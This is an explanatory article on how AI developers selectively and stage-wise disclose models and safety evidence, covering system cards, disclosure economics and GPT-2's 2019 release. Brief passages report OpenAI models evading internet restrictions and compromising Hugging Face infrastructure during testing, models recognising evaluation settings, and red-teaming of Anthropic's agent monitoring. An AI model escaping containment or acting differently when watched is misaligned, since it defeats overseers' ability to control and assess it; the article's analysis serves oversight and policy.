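# Staged and selective disclosure of information about AI systems by their developers

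## What developers can reveal, to whom and when

The companies that build large AI models know far more about them than anyone else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, and much of this never reaches policymakers. Developers have some legitimate reasons for withholding information, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping a model secure. But this leaves them mostly in control of what outsiders learn, which outsiders learn it and when. Disclosure, broadly defined, is a developer's release of a model, or of information about one, to anyone outside the company. It is selective when some people get more than others, and staged when it happens in steps.

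### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and returns an output, such as an answer. Its developer trains it on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the training sets the values of its internal parameters, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, study its internal workings and modify it. Most people use models only as part of a system, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines in its glossary as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or content filters. When a chatbot gives a harmless reply, the user usually can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter that blocked a harmful reply.

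Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered the ways developers give access to AI systems from fully closed to fully open. In the most extreme case of a fully closed system, only a select group at the company knows that it exists. At the next levels, the developer runs the model on its own servers, and people use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send inputs to the developer and get outputs back. The developer can also let people download the model's weights. In a fully open release, the developer releases everything, including the training data.

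Releasing a model for download, rather than only through an API, lets outsiders see more of how it works and gives the developer less control over it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes a closed model as one where text goes into a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and extra processing before and after, and text comes out. With an open-weight model, a researcher can compute the full probability distribution that the model assigns to its possible outputs. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a company that hosts its model can update the safety filters, cut off a user, monitor usage or shut the system down. The company can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer, and it can't recall the copy. According to the list in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI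 Models* (2026), the flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three large American developers, released in November 2026 are all closed.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it finds security flaws in software or deceives its user. A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards it promises at each. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026 the company announced that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the framework's "Critical" tier for cybersecurity. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and that it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to vetted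 users at first.

### Five things to disclose

Solaiman sorted the parts of a release into the model itself, the components that help others analyse its risks, and the components that help others rebuild it. That sorting suits the moment when a developer has finished training. It leaves little room for what happens to a model later, or for what the company intends to do, and outsiders now ask about both. A developer can disclose:

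- the model itself, through any of the forms of access above;
- how it made the model, meaning the data, the computing power (compute) and the architecture, which is the design of the network;
- test evidence, meaning results of evaluations and the methods behind them;
- events, such as security incidents and the use of models inside the company;
- policies and plans, such as a safety framework or a list of forbidden uses.

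These items depend on one another. For example, if a test's questions were also in the training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability, so readers need to know about the overlap to interpret the score. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, examined thirteen companies and found that none adequately disclosed this overlap. They also found that companies disclosed especially little about training data and compute. They suggest that copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe the data, and that companies may regard their compute as a competitive advantage.

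The public mostly gets test evidence from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models. The older form, the model card, is usually shorter. Some developers also write periodic risk reports, in which they make arguments about the risks of all their models, including unreleased ones.

Events are the hardest of the five for an outsider to discover alone. During internal testing in 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access and compromised the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that testing a model from outside leaves a gap, because the failure lay in how the developer monitored and contained its own models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno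 and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also report on ordinary internal use, including how long their models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, neither of which an outsider can learn by querying a public chatbot.

### Audiences and moments

Developers often share the same evidence in more or less detail depending on the audience. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the arrangement in Anthropic's framework at the time. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, would see the full report on a model's capabilities. Regular staff would get a summary without highly sensitive information, and the public would get key information without sensitive details. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues recommend a similar layering for internal use, with high-level summaries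 for the public and the sensitive details for trusted third parties and regulators. This is a sensible response to the risk of leaks, but the public has to trust whoever saw the fuller version.

Customers and chosen partners learn about a model by using it, but they may be using different versions. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and it is available only to organisations that pass a verification programme or use it through an enterprise security product. Someone who finds that Fable 5.2 refuses dangerous requests has therefore learned more about Fable's safeguards than about Mythos.

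External evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or review its claims. Most have worked through an API before release, so they learned about the model but little about the company. A newer arrangement gives evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a staff member of the non-profit evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

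Governments can also demand information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents to a state office. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe the risks to investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. However, Wang and Soni (2026), who saw the prospectus before the public did, noted in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that it gave no figure for spending on safety research.

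The timing of a disclosure determines what its audience can still do about it. Before a company starts using a model internally, an outside reviewer could in principle object to the plan. Before release, a reviewer can press for better safeguards, and software maintainers can repair flaws that the model has found. At release, customers can choose between products. After release, the remaining options are to repair, withdraw or compensate, and open weights cannot be withdrawn. The blog post *Staged release* distinguishes "release", which means use by people outside the company, from "deployment", which often includes internal use. The distinction matters because a company can use a model internally for a long time before releasing it. Under SB 53, developers have until deployment to publish their reports, and 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according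 to *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

The table lists the main channels. "Who decides" means who decides the content and timing of a disclosure, since the developer normally writes the document even when a law requires it.

| Channel | Usual moment | Who decides | Who receives | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
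| Open weights | At release, for good | Developer | Anyone with suitable hardware | The model's behaviour and internals, with or without its safeguards; not its training data |
| Public product or API | At release; the developer can change or end it | Developer | Users and paying customers | Outputs of the whole system, filters included |
| Access for chosen users | Often before or alongside wider release | Developer, which also picks the users | Vetted organisations and partners | Outputs, sometimes with fewer safeguards; the public depends on what these users may report |
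| Technical report on how the developer made the model | At release, later or never | Developer | Public | Very little without access to data and code |
| System card | Usually at release | Developer; some laws set a minimum | Public | Results that others can rerun, given the methods and the same version of the model |
| Risk report | Periodically | Developer | Public; reviewers may see a fuller version | The reasoning; the evidence only where the developer shows it |
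| Safety framework | Before the models it covers | Developer; some laws require one | Public | Whether later conduct matches it |
| External evaluation | Before release, after it, or during internal use | Developer grants access; both sides agree terms | Evaluator, then perhaps the public | For the evaluator, whatever the access allows; for the public, the evaluator's methods and independence |
| Incident report | After the event | Developer, within any legal deadline | Governments, affected parties, sometimes the public | The account, against records that somebody else holds |
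| Confidential report to a regulator | On a legal schedule | Law sets the topic; developer writes | Government | Whatever the regulator can ask for; nothing for the public |
| Investor filing | Before a share sale | Securities law sets the topics; developer writes | Investors and, once public, everyone | Financial figures, through auditors; statements about model risk mainly against later events |

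### Openness and transparency

People often use "open" and "transparent" interchangeably, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns against. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are publicly available, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. Meta released an open model without much transparency when it put the weights of Llama 4 online but published no technical report on the model.

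Llama 4 is not unusual. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. The 27 releases that offered weights but little else met 5.19 criteria on average, and the best of them met 10. Of these 27, 23 stated the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the developer had acquired it, and none broke it down by subject. The other 14 releases, which also came with training code and substantial information about the data, averaged 16.07. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that part of this gap follows from the definitions, because the code and data access that places a release in the second group also earns it points. Even without the comparison, an average of 5.19 out of 24 is low.

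Developers can keep a model's weights private and still disclose a lot about it. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, does not release its weights, but it ranked among the three most transparent of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored, and it disclosed roughly what its model cost to build. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, another closed model, includes unflattering results. In one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious security requests of all the models compared. Anthropic has been less open about how it builds its models. For the earlier Claude 4, Wan and colleagues gave it at most 3 of 34 points on data, compute and other inputs.

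Model weights and published documents reveal different things. A person who downloads Llama 4 can run any test on it but will not find out what the developer trained it on. A reader of Anthropic's card learns the results of many tests, including some on a variant with reduced safety training, but can't repeat the tests on that variant. On average, open developers disclose more than closed ones, and partly for that reason the European Union's AI Act exempts open models from transparency obligations unless they pose systemic risk. But Islam and Zaman's figures suggest that, at least for pretraining, releasing the weights does not make up for the missing documents.

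### When a disclosure is informative

The volume of a disclosure is a poor guide to its worth. A better test is whether, after the disclosure, an outsider can tell a safe system from an unsafe one better than before. (Safety is a matter of degree, and of use, but two categories are enough to show the logic.) In terms of probability, the outsider starts with some odds that the system is safe and multiplies them by a ratio:

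odds after = odds before × P(disclosure | safe) ÷ P(disclosure | unsafe)

The ratio is the chance of seeing this disclosure if the system is safe, divided by the chance of seeing it if the system is unsafe. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is 1, and the outsider learns nothing about the system's safety, even from a long document.

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, that every safe model passes a certain evaluation, and that the developer publishes the result either way. If the evaluation catches 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 30%, a pass lowers it to about 7%. The developer would report "the model passed" in both cases, so an outsider who doesn't know what share of dangerous models the evaluation catches can't tell which reduction to apply.

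System cards can leave readers unable to judge how dangerous a model is. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi reviewed OpenAI's card for that model and thought it unlikely to pose big new risks, but he based this largely on how people were reacting to the model. He was "very not confident" that the tests would have detected new dangerous capabilities. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst with a similar complaint about o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model. He couldn't tell from the multiple-choice tests whether it met the company's definition of "high risk", and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either.

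Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment. Anthropic similarly told investors in its prospectus that models' awareness of evaluations is "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety. That disclosure is useful because it gives readers a reason to treat a good test result as weaker evidence of safety. The prospectus's broader warning that advanced AI could pose existential risks is much less informative, because a company with good lawyers would probably include it whether or not its next model was safe.

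The strength of a good result as evidence also depends on whether the developer would have published a bad one. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets in which buyers can't observe the quality of an AI system, describes suppliers who highlight favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations and safety risks. If a developer publishes a test only when its model does well, outsiders see good results from both safe and unsafe models, and the ratio moves back towards 1.

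An outsider can learn almost nothing about any particular model from a safety framework when it is first published, since a careless company can publish a good one. The framework becomes useful later. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues argue that disclosures create a record against which others can assess a developer's future claims and practices. A published threshold, for example, lets outsiders judge a later test result, but only if the result becomes public and the developer hasn't rewritten the threshold in the meantime.

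## Why developers disclose, and what their silence tells

Economists have argued that a seller who can prove the quality of its product will do so even when the quality is mediocre, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. They call this unraveling. If it held fully for AI developers, a ban on lying would be enough for outsiders to learn how safe each system is. It holds only in part, and knowing how it fails helps outsiders judge how much to infer from a developer's silence.

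### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the exact number and can't lie about it, but he can be vague. Suppose he says the box holds at least six apples. If it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty.

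The same reasoning applies to AI developers under some strong assumptions. Suppose that every developer's system has a safety score and that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own score and can either prove it or stay silent. Outsiders rate a developer that discloses at its true score, and they rate every silent developer at the average score of the silent group. Each developer wants the highest rating it can get. Then:

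1. If all developers are silent, outsiders rate each of them at 0.5.
2. The developer with a score of 1 would do much better by disclosing, and everyone else above 0.5 would gain too. They all disclose.
3. The silent developers now have scores between 0 and 0.5, so outsiders lower their rating to 0.25. Everyone between 0.25 and 0.5 now gains by disclosing.
4. The rating of the silent falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose.

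These rounds don't actually have to happen. Suppose outsiders expected every developer below some cut-off t to stay silent. They would rate silent developers at t/2, and a developer just below t could almost double its rating by disclosing. So the only cut-off that can last is 0. Outsiders can work this out in advance, so Grossman's argument doesn't require them to have any experience with the seller. It also works for a monopolist. Grossman thought this important because buyers know least about new products, and a new product often has only one seller.

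In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product. He may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything.

In Grossman's model, a law that forces sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, since sellers already disclose everything they know.

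### What the argument assumes

The argument needs at least four conditions:

- outsiders can verify the evidence;
- sharing it costs the developer nothing;
- outsiders know that the developer has it;
- outsiders are sceptical of silence.

Milgrom said explicitly that the third condition is strong, since it requires that the buyer can verify both the product data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders can rarely verify that an AI developer has reported everything, because they don't have a list of the tests it ran. Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can take in only some of the data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. The same problem arises when a developer chooses which test results to report.

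Another assumption that fits AI poorly is that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. Every buyer prefers a box with more apples, but a test showing that a model can break into computer systems is bad news for a regulator and may be good news for a customer who wants a capable model. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, it disclosed a danger and advertised an ability. So an outsider can't treat every alarming disclosure as an admission against the developer's interest, and a developer's silence about capabilities doesn't necessarily mean that they are high.

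### When disclosure is costly

Suppose that disclosing costs a developer an amount c, in the same units as its rating. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) traces this version of the argument to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983). The cost may come from verifying the information, from lawsuits, or from how competitors and regulators use it.

If developers below a cut-off t stay silent, outsiders rate them at t/2, as before. A developer exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between disclosing, which leaves it with t − c, and staying silent, which gives it t/2:

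t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Only developers with scores above 2c disclose. If c is 0.1, those with scores below 0.2 stay silent. If c is 0.3, the cutoff rises to 0.6, and a developer with a score of 0.55 gets the same rating as one with 0.05. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

Outsiders rate the silent group at t/2, which equals c, so the more costly they believe disclosure to be, the better they think of a silent developer. A developer that convinced them the cost was 0.3 when it was really 0.1 would triple its rating without disclosing anything. Developers therefore have a motive to exaggerate how harmful disclosure would be.

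Bertomeu and colleagues show that, contrary to a common claim, everyone may disclose even when disclosure is costly. This happens when very bad outcomes are common enough that even a developer with a bad system would lose more than the disclosure cost c by staying silent and being grouped with developers of worse ones. AI safety could plausibly fit this case, since the worst systems might do far more damage than the typical one. But this would make developers disclose only if their audience thought of such disasters when it saw a gap in a document.

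Outsiders usually don't know a developer's cost of disclosure either. One developer may have good results that it can't publish without revealing something sensitive, while another has mediocre results and little reason to hide them. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, each company knows its own cost and outsiders can only guess at it. They fitted the model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. Many of these forecasts contained bad news, which the standard theory without random costs would rule out. So companies sometimes volunteer unflattering information, as Anthropic did when it published the low refusal rates of Claude Opus 5.5. By the same logic, some silent companies have nothing bad to hide, so silence is weaker evidence of bad results than in the simple model.

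### When the developer may have no evidence

Suppose now that disclosure is free again, but a developer has evidence of its score only with probability p. A developer without evidence can't prove that it has none, so one with a bad result can stay silent and hope outsiders assume it never ran the test. Bertomeu and colleagues credit this idea to Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988).

The silent group now has two parts. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average score is 1/2. A share p × t have evidence but score below the cut-off, and their average is t/2. The average of the whole silent group is therefore:

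[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer at the cut-off gets t if it discloses and this average if it doesn't, so the two must be equal. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) ÷ p

At p = 0.75, this gives (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 1/3. Among 100 developers, 25 have no evidence, 25 have evidence and hide it, and 50 disclose. An outsider should think it equally likely that a silent developer is hiding evidence or has none.

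The formula also implies that a share √(1 − p) of all developers stay silent, and that a share 1 − √(1 − p) of those silent developers have something to hide.

| Chance that a developer has evidence (p) | Cut-off below which it hides the evidence | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of the silent that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.44 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
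| 0.96 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Outsiders should read little into a developer's silence about a test if they think few developers run it, but they should treat silence as close to an admission of a bad result if they know that almost all developers do. So a rule requiring developers to run a test would lead to more disclosure even if publication stayed voluntary, provided outsiders knew about the rule. A developer's public promise to run a test before each release should have a similar effect if people believe the promise.

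The formula takes p as given, but a developer can partly control it. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, and can then truthfully say that it has no evidence of danger. It therefore matters to an outsider whether the test was cheap and an obvious one to run.

Disclosure costs and missing evidence together raise the cut-off below which a developer stays silent more than either does alone. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation that combines them. With a disclosure cost of c = 0.1 and a probability of p = 0.75 that the developer has evidence, the cut-off is about 0.44, compared with 0.2 for the cost alone and 0.33 for the missing evidence alone.

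### Whether people distrust silence enough

All of these calculations assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld. The senders seem to have understood this, since how much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

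A small change to the simple model illustrates how much this can matter. Suppose disclosure is free and every developer has evidence, but a share n of the audience treats silence as no news at all and rates a silent developer at 0.5. The rest rate it correctly at t/2. If developers care about their average rating, the cut-off is:

t = n × 0.5 + (1 − n) × t/2, so t = n ÷ (1 + n)

If a quarter of the audience is this trusting, the worst fifth of developers stay silent. Their average rating is 0.2, twice their true average score of 0.1, even though the other three quarters of the audience make no mistake.

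The finding about feedback is worrying for AI. A customer who buys an unreliable chatbot will notice its errors within days and can learn to distrust a vendor that published no accuracy figures. But with rare and severe harms, feedback may come late or never, and outsiders seldom find out what a silent developer knew. Regulators and professional analysts may, however, be more suspicious than players in a laboratory game.

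Some evidence suggests that developers lose little in the AI market by staying silent. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They counted safety-related keywords in each model's documentation and found almost no relation to popularity, with downloads explaining less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts. The count depended much more on who had developed the model. This is suggestive, but a keyword count is a crude measure of disclosure. And since all 500 models were popular, the sample can't show whether poor documentation keeps other models from becoming popular.

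Larger companies don't behave as the unraveling argument predicts either. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the transparency index by Wan and colleagues, who suggest they want to avoid a low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. If silence hurt them much, each would presumably have kept disclosing until it ran out of favourable things to reveal. The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are, so we can't tell from it whether the withheld information was bad.

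Other markets show a similar pattern. *When Life Gives You AI* notes that unraveling is often incomplete in practice. When nutrition labels are voluntary, for example, makers of healthier food disclose, while makers of unhealthier food often don't. The models with costs, missing evidence or trusting buyers predict roughly this result.

### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman's seller can't lie about the number of apples in a box because anyone can open it and count them. Outsiders can't check many statements about AI this way, such as a developer's claim that it takes safety very seriously. Grossman's own example of an unverifiable claim is a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim isn't detailed enough to verify, partly because nobody knows what "best" means.

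Economists call free, unverifiable messages cheap talk. In the standard model (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey coarse information, but less of it as their interests diverge. A developer that always wants a higher safety rating can't convey even that much, because every developer, safe or unsafe, would use any sentence that raised the rating, and outsiders would then have no reason to respond to it. Laws that penalise false statements help, but only when the statements are precise enough to be false.

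This is one reason a test result with its method attached is more useful than a general assurance. Chae and colleagues found that the safety sections of model cards often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content", without explanations of how anyone had tested the model or under what conditions its safeguards failed. Such a warning could apply to almost any model, as could the one about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus.

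Grossman proposed that sellers who can't prove quality could offer warranties instead. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can still promise to pay if one breaks down. A maker of bad cars would have to pay more often, so buyers become suspicious of anyone who offers less than a full warranty. The argument requires that both sides can observe the failure that the warranty covers, and that the buyer can't affect how likely it is.

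AI developers could perhaps offer warranties against narrow failures, but warranties would work poorly for the risks that worry people most. A user can cause harm by deliberately misusing a model, so harm doesn't reliably show how well the developer did its work. The victims may never have bought anything from the developer. And a company can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

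Developers may also have easier ways to win trust than by proving their claims. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Grossman's and Milgrom's ideas to AI products. It defines verifiable disclosure as AI output that makes the user's own checking easier, which is different from publishing safety tests. It argues that where many similar products compete, companies can increase usage by showing signs of trustworthiness and flattering users, instead of by providing output that users can check. If this is right, competition doesn't necessarily push developers towards disclosure, although it would in Grossman's market.

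### Reasons for withholding information

In the models above, c stands for everything that makes disclosure unattractive. Developers and their defenders give specific reasons for withholding information, and some of these reasons justify more withholding than others.

| Reason | When it is a good one | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The details would help someone do harm that they otherwise couldn't do | Whether the developer still publishes the overall result, and shows the details to somebody it doesn't control |
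| Trade secrets | Rivals could copy something valuable | Whether similar companies publish the same item, or the developer itself once did |
| Speeding up rivals | Publication would help less careful developers catch up | Whether the developer also keeps quiet about advances that make it look good |
| Legal exposure | A truthful statement would invite lawsuits or penalties | Whether the developer discloses once the law protects it |

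**Misuse.** *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants agreed that disclosure can improve preparedness and accountability, but worried that too much detail could help people cause harm. Like Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, they wanted the sensitive details to go only to trusted bodies. They also suggested that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. If so, the risk of misuse can justify withholding the steps of an attack, but hardly the number of tests or whether the AI model passed them.

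The argument also depends on what attackers could find out by themselves. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to model how to release AI systems that have both helpful and harmful uses. In the model, an attacker searches for a flaw, and as AI reduces the effort of searching towards zero, the attacker finds it with or without disclosure. The timing of disclosure then no longer protects the defender, whose only remaining advantage is having a newer AI system than the attacker. The paper concerns the release of capabilities rather than the publication of safety evidence, and its conclusion may not apply to areas where attackers need more than information, such as biology. But it implies that "attackers could use this" is a weaker reason for withholding information when attackers have good AI of their own.

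**Trade secrets.** Outsiders can test a claim of trade secrecy by comparing companies. IBM disclosed six items in the 2025 transparency index that no other company disclosed, according to Wan and colleagues. A rival that calls one of these a trade secret should be able to explain why IBM could publish it without hurting itself. The rival may have a good answer, such as that IBM competes in a different market. Outsiders can also compare a company with its own past. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It evidently knew how to measure these things, so it's unlikely that it lacked the data, and either its costs or its priorities had probably changed.

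A developer may withhold information because it believes that it is more careful than its competitors and that publishing its methods would help them catch up. This reason can be sincere, but outsiders can't easily check it. It applies to good news at least as much as to bad news, so it doesn't explain why a company would advertise its training breakthroughs but cite competition when asked about failed safety tests. It also justifies withholding methods much better than withholding results, because knowing that a competitor's model failed a test usually doesn't help a company build a better one.

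**Legal exposure** is often a true reason for silence, and the amounts can be large. Anthropic settled the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion. Unlike the other reasons, though, this one shouldn't reassure anyone. A developer that did something wrong has more to fear from the courts than one that didn't, so the worse the news, the more a developer risks by disclosing it. An outsider who fully believes the explanation should still think somewhat less of a developer that gives it. Some of the workshop participants suggested safe harbours, meaning legal protection for those who report risks, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help everyone.

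### Telling a reason from an excuse

A developer's stated reason for withholding information is usually weak evidence of its real reason. If outsiders believed "we can't publish this for security reasons", a developer with a bad result would say it too. So outsiders have to look at what the developer does.

To interpret a developer's silence, it is most useful to know whether the silence depends on the test result. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one model in ten is dangerous. If a developer never publishes the details of any biological test, their absence is equally likely for safe and dangerous models, and the chance of danger stays at 10%. Suppose instead that it withholds a summary result for 20% of its safe models and 80% of its dangerous ones. Out of 100 models, it would then withhold results for 18 safe ones and 8 dangerous ones, so a model whose result is withheld has about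 a 31% chance of being dangerous. The developer might give the same explanation for either policy.

Outsiders can't observe these percentages directly, but they can get some idea of them. A developer can announce what it will publish before it runs the tests and knows whether the results are embarrassing. If it then keeps to the list, outsiders can infer little about the results from what it leaves out. If it drops an item that it has published for each earlier model, outsiders should be suspicious, and more so if it gives no explanation. This comparison requires a record of several releases, so it is hard to apply to a new company.

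Outsiders can also offer the developer a way to disclose that avoids the harm it describes. A company that worries about misuse could show the full evidence to a government body with security clearance. One that worries about its trade secrets could let an external evaluator read the documents under a confidentiality agreement. Such arrangements lower c in the model, so fewer developers should stay silent. However, c would not fall to zero, because reviewers take up staff time and may leak. But if a developer turns down a secure and confidential review and still gives misuse or trade secrets as its only reason for silence, it probably has other reasons too.

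## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that isn't sure whether a model is dangerous can release it in steps and use what it learns from each step to decide on the next. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, but outsiders know a lot about its release because OpenAI published what it measured and a researcher later interviewed several of the people involved.

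### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It built four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the largest version and release a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It worried that people would use the largest version to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or produce abusive posts in bulk. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explained that the delays between releases left time to analyse risks and to use findings from smaller versions in decisions about larger ones.

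OpenAI developed the plan as it went. According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, OpenAI at first seemed to intend only a partial release. It began to call the process "staged release" in May.

| Month (2019) | Version released | Released alongside it | Readers' credibility score for its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
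| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper | Not measured |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs of all four versions; a simple detector | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | Template agreement for sharing models; first report | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Stronger detector; updated report | 6.91 |

OpenAI also gave four university groups early access to the larger versions. Some partners signed an agreement that let them use the model for non-commercial research, and some got an interface for generating text.

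Two researchers working with OpenAI, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, produced the credibility scores. For each version of the model, they showed 200 readers one story each, drawn from 300 the model had written, and asked how believable, accurate and clear it was. The difference between the two largest versions was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that this made it more inclined to release the full model. But all the stories continued the first sentence of the same newspaper article, about the seizure of a North Korean ship, so the result may not hold for other topics.

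A second partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, fine-tuned GPT-2 by training it further on a small set of texts by white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. The resulting models mostly produced propaganda that fitted the ideology of their training texts.

OpenAI studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's text. On text generated without restrictions on word choice, its simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest. The stronger detector reached about 95% for the largest version. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. To see why, suppose that one in a hundred posts on a website is machine-written and that a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 of the 9,900 human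 ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten flags would be right.

OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical skill, and the talk had declined by mid-May. It saw no code for large-scale misuse, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

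### Three conditions for a useful stage

A stage delays the benefits of a model, so it should give something in return. It is useful only if:

- somebody observes something relevant during it;
- the observation could change the next decision;
- nobody else releases an equivalent model first.

The third condition matters because holding a model back doesn't keep it from attackers who can download a similar one elsewhere.

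OpenAI learned a lot during the nine months, but much of it didn't depend on the public releases. Staff and partners could use the unreleased versions, so they could have measured the credibility and detectability of the model's output without releasing anything. OpenAI could learn what strangers would do with the model only by releasing it publicly. It saw many harmless uses, such as completing code and correcting grammar, and no strong evidence of misuse.

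The lack of misuse was only weak evidence that the next version would be safe. If spammers adopt a model only once it writes well enough to need no human editing, they would ignore every version below that level, and monitoring would give no warning before the release that crossed it. But readers gave the two largest versions about the same credibility scores, so the lack of misuse in the months after August was better evidence about the full model than the lack of misuse in the months after February.

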